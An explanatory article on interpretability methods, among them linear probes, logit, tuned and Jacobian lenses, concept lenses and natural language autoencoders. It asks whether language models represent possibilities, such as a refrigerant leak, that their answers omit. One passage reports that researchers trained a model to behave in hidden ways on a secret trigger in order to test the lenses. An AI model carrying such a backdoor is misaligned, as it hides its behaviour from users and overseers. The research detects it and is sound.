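# Probing language models for possibilities they represent but do not mention

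## What does it mean to represent a possibility without saying it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should come next. Along the way it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Some of them study whether the activations show that a model computed a possibility that its answer leaves out.

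Suppose someone writes that a refrigerator runs all day but no longer cools, and asks what could be wrong. The model replies that dust may cover the condenser coils, the fan may have failed, or the door seal may have worn out. It does not mention that refrigerant may have leaked from the sealed circuit, which a repair technician would list. The omission has three possible explanations. The model may not have represented a leak at all while it processed the message. It may have represented a leak but given it too low a probability to be worth listing. Or it may have represented a leak, given it a fair probability, and still left it out, for instance because its training had rewarded short answers. The reply is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A checklist of causes fixes the first problem, more facts about the refrigerator fix the second, and the third requires different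 training.

### Unawareness and zero probability

Economists and logicians have studied the difference between unawareness and doubt in people since the 1980s. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. The standard way to formalize it goes back to Fagin and Halpern in 1988, and Halpern and Rêgo (2009) restate it in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*. It starts with a set of possible worlds, some of which the agent considers possible. The agent implicitly knows a statement φ, written K(φ), if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. Each world also has a set of statements the agent is aware of there, and A(φ) means that φ belongs to that set. Explicit knowledge, X(φ), requires both K(φ) and A(φ). For example, the refrigerator may contain a sealed gas circuit in every world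 a homeowner considers possible, but the homeowner does not explicitly know this because the thought has never come up.

Most of this literature also assumes that an agent is aware of a statement exactly when they are aware of every elementary proposition in it. "The refrigerant has leaked" and "the refrigerant has not leaked" share their one elementary proposition, so an agent is aware of both or of neither. This symmetry separates unawareness from a probability of zero, as *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also notes. Someone who gives the leak probability zero gives its absence probability one, whereas someone who is unaware has no opinion on either. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) makes the same point in measure-theoretic terms, noting that an unforeseen event has an unforeseen complement, unlike an event of measure zero.

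Schipper extends the symmetry to choices. An event is null for a person if the payoffs attached to it do not affect the person's preferences. For someone certain that there is no leak, the leak is null but its absence is not, because every payoff the person expects depends on that absence. For someone unaware of the possibility of a leak, both are null. Schipper gives the example of someone buying a firm without having read the fine print of the purchase agreement. The buyer values the action under the label "buy the firm", and the liabilities in the fine print do not enter the valuation. The label matters because a bet that named a liability would make the buyer aware of it, and so could not measure the buyer's unawareness.

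The same difficulty rules out simply asking the model. Halpern and Rêgo point out that, under the vocabulary assumption, an agent cannot explicitly know that it is unaware of a specific fact. It can know that there is something it is unaware of, as a family doctor knows that specialists are aware of treatments she has never thought of. So a model that replies "there may be causes I have not thought of" may be right, but its reply does not identify the leak as one of them.

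### A mention that carries no evidence

Naming the possibility can still be informative if one looks at what changes afterwards. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing his costs, and who has never conceived of some of the cost levels he could have. Before she offers a contract, he may tell her that these levels exist. The paper distinguishes her unawareness from assigning those levels probability zero by considering messages that contain no evidence, such as the question "have you considered X?" or the tautology "X may or may not be the case". A buyer who is certain that X is false has no reason to change her mind on hearing them, while a buyer who had never thought of X realises that she had left something out, and may reassess everything.

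By Bayes' rule, the odds on a leak after a message equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the message's probability if there is a leak to its probability if there is none. An uninformative message is equally probable either way, so the ratio is one and the odds do not change. This holds whether the prior is zero or 0.3. So an uninformative mention of a leak should not change the belief of anyone who was already aware of the possibility, and a change after such a mention suggests that the person was unaware of it.

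Francetich and Schipper update a newly aware buyer's beliefs by a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the relative likelihood of the old possibilities that she still cannot rule out. If she had thought two cost levels equally likely at one half each, then after hearing of a third she might give each of the three a third, but she must still treat the original two as equally likely. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Nor does this pattern alone show that someone was unaware, since a person who always had the leak in mind, and who now gets evidence that bears only on the leak, will also scale down the other causes in proportion. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether the message gave evidence about the leak or just mentioned it.

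Real messages usually convey some information. In Francetich and Schipper's own model, the buyer learns from the contractor's choice to speak. If she is unaware only of high costs, a contractor with such costs will tell her about them, because otherwise no contract on offer would cover his costs. If she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, go further and doubt that reverse Bayesianism suits agents who can reflect on their own ignorance. In their example, someone watches a colleague do questionable things and concludes that the colleague is irrational. He then becomes aware of a possibility he had missed. Nobody has told him whether it is true, but he now sees that he did not fully understand the situation, and he thinks it more likely that the colleague had reasons.

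Both complications apply to prompts. People who ask "have you considered a refrigerant leak?" probably have reason to suspect one more often than people who don't, and a model trained on human text may well have learned this pattern. Its answer may then shift towards the leak even though it represented that possibility from the start.

A recent experiment shows how hard the result is to interpret. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) argue that language models do not represent what they don't know about a user's life. They gave five models 30 requests for advice, about a job offer or marathon training, for example, combined with 10 invented user profiles. In one condition, the prompt also listed six kinds of personal circumstances, including health, deadlines and dependents, and marked each as unknown. Another language model, GPT-5.2, counted how many relevant missing factors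 each answer raised. The five models averaged between 1.75 and 2.55 factors without the list and between 3.53 and 5.80 with it.

We would expect this if the models had been unaware and the list made them aware. But a list of blanks also signals that someone wants the blanks discussed, so a model that was aware but silent would respond in the same way. Litvak and Liu also report that naming the categories without the "unknown" slots did not recover the full effect, which is hard to explain by unawareness alone. The study is a single preprint, and this evidence comes from scored answers, not activations.

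### Why output probabilities do not settle it

One might hope to skip the mention and read the model's probabilities directly. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the next position in the text it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in that vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

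The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token receives a positive probability, and so does every finite string of tokens, whose probability is a product of such terms. A token that scores 20 points below the leader still gets up to about two chances in a billion. "The refrigerant has leaked" has some probability of coming next after any prompt whatever, a recipe for bread included. (Exact zeros do occur in practice, but they come from rounding, or from a sampling setting that cuts off unlikely tokens.)

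The output therefore does not capture the theory's distinction between a probability of zero and no probability at all. A cutoff does not recover this distinction, because unawareness and doubt can both result in a tiny token probability. The softmax also gives the probability that a token comes next, not the probability that the refrigerant has leaked. "Leak" may score low because the model is about to write "loss of coolant", or because the sentence so far calls for an adjective.

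That leaves the computation before the softmax. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token position. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into the scores z. The layers also carry information between positions, but a causal mask blocks each position from reading later ones, so the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t.

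This makes omissions easier to study. If a prompt describes the refrigerator before asking about a leak, the question cannot affect the activations over the description, so an experimenter can examine them knowing that the later mention of a leak has not contaminated the measurement. However, the description itself may contain hints, such as a hissing noise. The model may also compute candidate causes only while it writes the answer, when its own earlier words are part of the input.

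### Five claims in one word

When researchers write that a model "represents" the leak, they may mean any of the following:

1. The knowledge is stored. The weights, which are the numbers that training fixed, contain the connection between warm refrigerators and lost refrigerant.
2. It is active. On this input, the model's activations carry something specific to a leak.
3. It is decodable. Some readout, meaning a method that turns activations into a score, a list of words or a description, can recover it.
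4. It is used. What the model writes depends on it.
5. The model entertains it as a hypothesis, that is, as a candidate explanation of this fault in this refrigerator.

Storage is the easiest to establish. If a model can correctly say, in a fresh conversation, what happens when a refrigerator loses its refrigerant, it has stored that fact. Models will nearly always answer correctly about a fact this common, so unawareness in a language model must usually mean that the model did not use its stored knowledge on this occasion, rather than that it could not conceive of the event, which is what Schipper means by the term. The formal theory offers little help with this gap between storing knowledge and using it. Halpern and Rêgo remark that a more computational notion of awareness would be of interest, but that their vocabulary assumption does not seem appropriate for it, and they leave it to future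 work.

To show that a representation of a leak is active, one has to measure it on the input in question, before any mention of a leak, and compare the result with similarly worded inputs that give no reason to think of one, such as text about an unplugged refrigerator. A signal that appears for every household repair would not be specific enough.

Decodability is imperfect evidence of representation, although a readout is the only way to see a model's activity. A readout may miss a possibility the model represents, so it is unclear whether a missing signal can ever show unawareness. It may also detect one the model does not represent. For example, a classifier trained on labelled examples can pick up "the compressor runs constantly" and "something hisses" from the activations and infer the leak from them, even if the model never did. A claim of decodability therefore requires success on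 new inputs, and a claim that the model itself made the inference requires controls for what the readout could have inferred from the words.

Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention. Researchers can remove the supposed leak component from the activations or replace it with another concept. If the answer changes as they predicted, and an equally large change in a random direction does not affect it, then the model was using that component. But the model might have used it for something other than diagnosis. A representation of refrigerant could influence the choice of technical vocabulary without helping the model work out the fault.

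Showing that a model entertains a hypothesis requires the most demanding evidence, which has to come from how the representation behaves across many prompts. The representation should strengthen when the user reports an oily residue near the pipes and weaken when a technician finds the pressure normal. It should apply to this refrigerator and not to the neighbour's, and it should influence which question the model asks next. A language model can have the sealed circuit, the gas and the hiss all active and still fail to combine them into the hypothesis. The analogy with decision theory fails here, because *A partial-state space model of unawareness* assumes agents who reason with perfect logic about everything they are aware of.

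Because awareness of a leak includes awareness of its absence, a signal that indicates only that the model represents the possibility of a leak should persist after the technician has ruled the leak out. This signal can be evidence that the model is aware of the possibility, but it cannot distinguish a model that considers a leak unlikely from one that considers it likely but does not mention it. That requires a separate measure of how probable the model considers the leak, one that does not rely on the model's own report.

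## How are unspoken concepts read from a model's activations?

Every readout starts from a single activation, written h below. In large models h has several thousand coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Directions in activation space correspond to recognisable concepts more often. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, describes the usual working assumption that a concept behaves roughly like a direction, so adding the right vector to h strengthens the concept and removing it weakens it. The dot product v·h, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results, measures how far h extends along a direction v. Most readouts consist of such dot products and differ mainly in where v comes from.

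### Linear probes

A linear probe gets its direction from labelled examples. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a refrigerant leak. She writes a few hundred descriptions of faulty refrigerators, half of which point to a leak, runs the model on all of them, and records h at the last token of each. She then looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

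comes out close to 1 for the leak descriptions and close to 0 for the others. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the correct labels are as probable as possible. With thousands of coordinates and only hundreds of examples, some w will nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe on descriptions they kept out of the fitting.

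p is an estimate of the label, not the probability of a leak. It would be lower if the researcher had fitted the probe to a set in which one description in ten pointed to a leak, so it does not measure how likely the model considers the leak.

The meaning of w depends on how the two groups of examples differ. If the leak descriptions often mention a hiss, w may point towards hissing instead of a leak. The researcher can reduce this problem with matched pairs, for example by writing each description twice, with the pressure gauge far below normal in one version and at normal in the other. But even matched pairs differ in some words, and *J-Space* warns that a direction from contrasting examples can mix the target concept with whatever else differs between them.

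A simpler variant skips the fitting and subtracts one average from another:

w = (mean of h over examples with the property) − (mean of h over examples without it).

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used this difference of means to find concepts that a model must work out silently. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is by Anthropic researchers and mostly concerns Anthropic's Claude models. For a concept such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts in the set. Anything the prompts share apart from China should mostly cancel out. For concepts they could name openly, they took the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

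### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens does not require examples. It applies the last step of the model's own computation to an activation from the middle:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here W_U is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling the model applies to its final vector. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled activation, so the matrix provides a ready-made direction for every token. The resulting list shows what the model would predict next if the remaining layers added nothing.

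The logit lens works only if a middle layer encodes a concept along the same direction as the last layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Only the last layers have to match the output matrix, and a middle layer can use whatever direction suits the computation that follows. They also cite Belrose and colleagues, who found that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

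*J-Space* gives an example from a 34-layer version of Gemma, an open model by Google. The prompt is the unfinished sentence "The animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens produces continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct for the change of directions between layers. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a constant vector c so that

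tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + c))

matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. As a result, the tuned lens is good at predicting the answer from early layers. For someone looking for what the answer leaves out, this is a drawback. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer was "red" and which required the model to think of Mars first. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. They describe this as skipping ahead to the output. In the first third of the model, they also found that almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant c, which is the same for every input.

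### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained map with an average of derivatives. A small change to h at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. The changes in these final vectors are proportional to the change in h, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final vector moves per unit of change in coordinate j of h.

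A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: what a direction in h generally makes the model say, and what it happens to do in that prompt. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per coordinate and prompt, but researchers need to do this only once per model. Each reading afterwards takes one matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code differs slightly from the formula, in that it sums over the later positions instead of averaging and skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, where activations are atypical.

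Suppose a model has three coordinates and a vocabulary of three words, whose rows in W_U are leak = (1, 0, 0), fan = (0, 1, 0) and door = (0, 0, 1). At some middle layer, h = (1, 3, 2). Without normalization, the logit lens scores are these coordinates, so leak gets 1, fan 3 and door 2. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%, which ranks fan first.

Suppose we now measure the derivatives. On one prompt, raising the second coordinate of h by a small ε moves the final vector by (1.4ε, 0.6ε, 0). On another prompt, the same change moves it by (0.6ε, −0.6ε, 0). The average is (ε, 0, 0), so the second column of J is (1, 0, 0). Averaging cancels the effect on "fan", which depended on the prompt, and keeps the effect on "leak". If the first column is (0, 1, 0) and the third is (0, 0, 1), then J h = (3, 1, 2). The J-lens therefore ranks "leak" first with 67%, then "door",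 then "fan". The middle layer had encoded the leak along a direction that the output matrix assigns to "fan".

A tuned lens could give another ranking, because it would learn to put "door" first if its training text usually continued with "door" after activations like this one. Neel Nanda explains the difference similarly in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned. A regression captures everything that tends to follow when the model represents a concept, including the results of later computation. A derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing the concept, and a very small increase does not trigger that later computation.

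The two approaches are closer than this suggests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian mathematically to the best linear readout and works out where the two diverge. The connection relies on Stein's lemma. For a normally distributed vector x with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a smooth function g, the lemma states that

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ).

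The left side is an averaged derivative, and the right side is the slope of a linear regression. But activations are not normally distributed, and the output also depends on other positions, whose contents correlate with h. The regression attributes some of those positions' influence to h, while the derivative holds their contents fixed.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) cautions that the J-lens percentages show what content the model could put into words later, not what the next token will be. They are also not the model's degrees of belief, so 67% for "leak" in the example above does not mean that the model assigns a 67% probability to a leak.

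Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why words the model might output later reveal what it is computing now. When the model processes "Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, including his connection to basketball, before the rest of the sentence shows which fact is needed. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point but a plausible later one, so derivatives with respect to later outputs detect it. This explanation fits Anthropic's own tests, in which versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

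### How well the lenses work

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted the concept as found if it was among a lens's top k words at any layer, and they tested many values of k. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, and large for multilingual prompts, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost none of the concepts for associations and poetry. Counting a hit at any layer gives each lens many chances, so the differences between the lenses are more informative than the absolute rates. At predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens worst through most of the network.

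The J-lens needs little data. On Sonnet 4.5, it outperformed both other lenses even when Gurnee and colleagues averaged over only 10 sequences. In *J-Space*'s Gemma example, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens shows "spider", and ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24.

Results from outside Anthropic are mixed. Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. A forum post, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, reports a failure on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On the post's main measure, the logit lens outperformed the J-lens in all 11 layers, whether the J-lens was computed from 30 sequences or 150. The J-lens ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands almost until the last layer. This rank largely measures how well a lens predicts the output, which the J-lens does badly on Claude too. But the post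 also reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on a task where, in theory, it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the kind of representations that the J-lens is meant to find.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses more indirectly. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to behave in hidden ways when the prompt contained a secret trigger, and compared its weights with those of the original model. They then used each lens to translate the main directions of change into words, and checked how highly a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. The J-lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank for all layers combined, because it raised the rank of the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings.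 It averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts on practice tasks. This weighting requires labelled concepts, so the J++-lens loses part of the J-lens's advantage of needing no labels.

### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. Since the vocabulary has more tokens than h has coordinates, there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors, and most of them are uninformative. In practice, however, only a few of these vectors are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all vectors of the form

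c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0,

where v₁ to v_k are any k J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds approximately.

In the three-word example, the J-lens vectors are (0, 1, 0) for "leak", (1, 0, 0) for "fan" and (0, 0, 1) for "door". With k = 2, the closest we can get to h = (1, 3, 2) is three times the leak vector plus twice the door vector, which gives (0, 3, 2). The remainder is (1, 0, 0). The J-space is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two of its members may require more than k vectors and so fall outside it.

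The J-space component in this example makes up 13/14 of the squared length of h, but in real models the share is far smaller. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. That many J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or information, but the result does mean that most of the variation in activations lies outside what this small set of word directions can express. Even the difference-of-means probes for unspoken concepts had only about 10 to 15% of their variance inside the J-space, so a probe and a J-lens vector for the same concept can point in quite different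 directions.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent lists of concepts in layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the word the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could verbalize or encode them in a form that the J-lens cannot read.

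### Phrases and sentences

"Refrigerant leak" is more than one token, though "leak" alone may be a single token. The J-lens shows such multi-token concepts in fragments, for instance "black" for blackmail, and someone has to recognise the full concept from the fragment.

One solution is to build a direction for every word in a longer list. For their template lens, Gurnee and colleagues chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that stop just before each word would naturally come next. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and computed

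t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. This is a difference of means, corrected for coordinates that vary together. The method handles words of several tokens well but sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

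Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid a fixed list. Their Concept Lens first proposes phrases. It takes words from the J-lens ranking as possible beginnings, shows the model the original text, and lets it complete each beginning into a concept, so that "black" may become "black hole". To score a phrase C, it then asks the model to remember C and places an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris", after it. The activations over that sentence still contain traces of C, which the method extracts as a weighted average:

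v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t).

Here μ_t is the usual activation at position t of the sentence, and the weights α_t sum to one. The score measures how closely the directions of norm(J v_C) and norm(J h) match, where h is the activation under study. If v_C and h come from different layers, the method first converts v_C to the layer of h.

Gong and colleagues tested this on five open models, using 2,400 prompts that required a phrase as an unstated intermediate step. On average, the correct phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of the prompts when the method used the J-lens and 54.5% when it used the R-lens, another token lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the model didn't propose the correct phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. Because the model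 has the original text as input when it proposes phrases, only the score of "refrigerant leak", not its presence among the candidates, is evidence about h.

Natural language autoencoders go further and describe an activation in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also at Anthropic, train two copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. A reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average squared error

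L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

Before this joint training, both copies train on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. They recover about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60 to 80% by the end of joint training. A low error doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, since the two networks could in principle develop a private code. The initial training and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text keep the descriptions readable. They can still contain invented details, and because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may draw conclusions from h that the original model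 never drew.

### What has to be named in advance

The most important difference between these methods for finding possibilities that a model does not mention is that a probe requires the researcher to think of the concept beforehand. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes probes as testing individual concepts with curated labels, and lenses as reading out the whole output distribution without task-specific labels. A researcher who has never heard of refrigerant cannot write examples of refrigerant leaks, so she cannot train a probe for them. The J-lens could still show her the word "leak".

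A researcher can train a probe for anything she can collect examples of, such as "the fault is in the sealed circuit, although the user blames the fan". No single token expresses this. A J-lens list might contain "circuit", "fan" and "wrong", but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list does not show how its concepts are connected. The token "leak" in a list could refer to the refrigerant or to water under the vegetable drawer, or it could appear because the model has just ruled out a leak.

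A list of 25 words at each of 25 layers and 200 positions has 125,000 entries, so a researcher looking for "leak" may well find it somewhere by chance. She can guard against this by fixing the word, the layers and the cutoff before looking, and by comparing the result with prompts about an unplugged refrigerator. But then she has named the possibility in advance and is using the J-lens vector for "leak" as a probe. Gurnee and colleagues use it this way to measure whether a specific concept is present. Its advantage over an ordinary probe is that the direction does not depend on her choice of examples.

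The phrase and sentence methods fall in between. The template lens needs a list of words, but the user doesn't have to guess which of them matter. The Concept Lens can find only concepts that the model proposes. A natural language autoencoder needs neither a list nor a guess, but someone still has to decide which of its claims to take seriously.

### Changing an activation

To test whether the model uses what a readout shows, researchers change h and let the remaining layers run as usual. These interventions need a direction v, which can come from a probe or a lens.

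Steering adds the direction to the activation:

h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Ablation removes the component along the direction entirely. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) writes it as

h ← h − (h·d)d,

where d is v scaled to length one. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts s and t. Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

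c = V⁺h, then h ← h + V(c′ − c).

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two numbers in c that best describe h as a combination of v_s and v_t, and c′ is c with its two numbers swapped. The pseudoinverse is necessary because word directions usually overlap. The vectors for "leak" and "drip", for example, probably share a large component, which plain dot products would count twice. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

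In the three-word example, h = (1, 3, 2) and the leak vector is (0, 1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (1, 5, 2), which raises the J-lens score for "leak" from 3 to 5. Ablation gives (1, 0, 2), and the score falls to 0. Swapping "leak" and "fan" changes c from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so h becomes (3, 1, 2). The J-lens now ranks "fan" first, and the score for "door" stays at 2.

A natural language autoencoder allows a different kind of steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, for example by replacing every mention of a rabbit with a mouse, and pass both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, then serves as the direction:

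h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The direction can therefore represent a change that no single word describes, but an edit may also alter parts of the description unrelated to h.

Interventions using the J-lens have larger effects than those using the logit lens or the tuned lens. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction of the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses, in terms of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, considers the logit lens and the tuned lens largely unsuitable for interventions. That seems too strong, since Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues that redirected answers along logit-lens directions.

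Errors in a direction cause more problems for interventions than for reading. Nanda expects an ablation to remove only part of a concept, because the J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. A researcher can compensate by subtracting more than the full component, but this also moves h further along the incorrect part of the vector and may disrupt unrelated computations.

Another weakness of swaps is that they hardly change anything when h contains little of either concept, or equal amounts of both, because they only exchange the amounts already present. Gurnee and colleagues found that their swaps failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens. In such cases the model may not rely on the concept, or may represent it along a direction that the J-lens vector misses.

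## Do models represent things that neither the prompt nor the answer names?

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this sentence and found "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

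The readout alone would be weak evidence, because "spider" is closely associated with "webs" and might be active without contributing to the answer. The swap makes this unlikely, because the model then answered 6, the number of legs an ant has. An intervention that merely confused the model could have produced any number.

### Facts the model has to infer

Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the model has to get from the description to the spider and from the spider to its legs. They studied such questions before the J-lens existed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang et al., 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It found substantial evidence that models recall the unnamed singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they then use him to identify his mother. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024)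 found that models identify the unnamed person or thing in earlier layers and answer the question about it in later ones, which may lack the necessary knowledge.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated their swap on 50 two-hop prompts. For each prompt, they picked a random replacement from the same category as the true intermediate concept, and they counted the swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the most probable next token. The swap succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

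The model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". The researchers swapped intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", and answers, such as "8" for "6", at different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, taking the median. This is evidence against another explanation for the successful swaps, in which the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", and "ant" a little of "6". Exchanging the animals would then also exchange the numbers, without the model having to look anything up, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

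In a further test on 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers started from ordinary probes instead of J-lens vectors. They split the difference-of-means direction for each unspoken concept, such as China, into its J-space part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to match the new concept on 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping only the remainder did so on 28%, although the remainder carries most of the probe's variance. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

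Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder influences the answer mainly by leading later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. This is plausible, but holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength, so the original concept may have outweighed the remainder. Either way, a probe for China could work very well while responding mostly to a part of the activation that has little influence on the answer.

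The unspoken words can be in a different language from the prompt and the answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model gave the Chinese word for "big". When they replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". A J-lens vector for an English word can therefore represent a concept that the model uses in several languages.

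Nanda's replication on Qwen and the phrase experiments by Gong and colleagues, both described above, suggest that such unspoken steps also occur in models other than Claude, though the attempt on the much smaller GPT-2 failed.

### Plans and running totals

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and applied the J-lens at the start of the second line, where it showed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance and was writing towards it.

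Natural language autoencoders give a similar result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 continue a couplet whose first line is about someone grabbing a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that, at the end of that line, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. In Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's description of the line break also mentioned a rabbit. When the researchers steered the model strongly enough with the rabbit-to-mouse edit described above, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced clumsy lines, so the edit did not give the model a complete alternative plan.

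In both cases the planned word does eventually appear in the answer. It is unspoken only at the moment of measurement.

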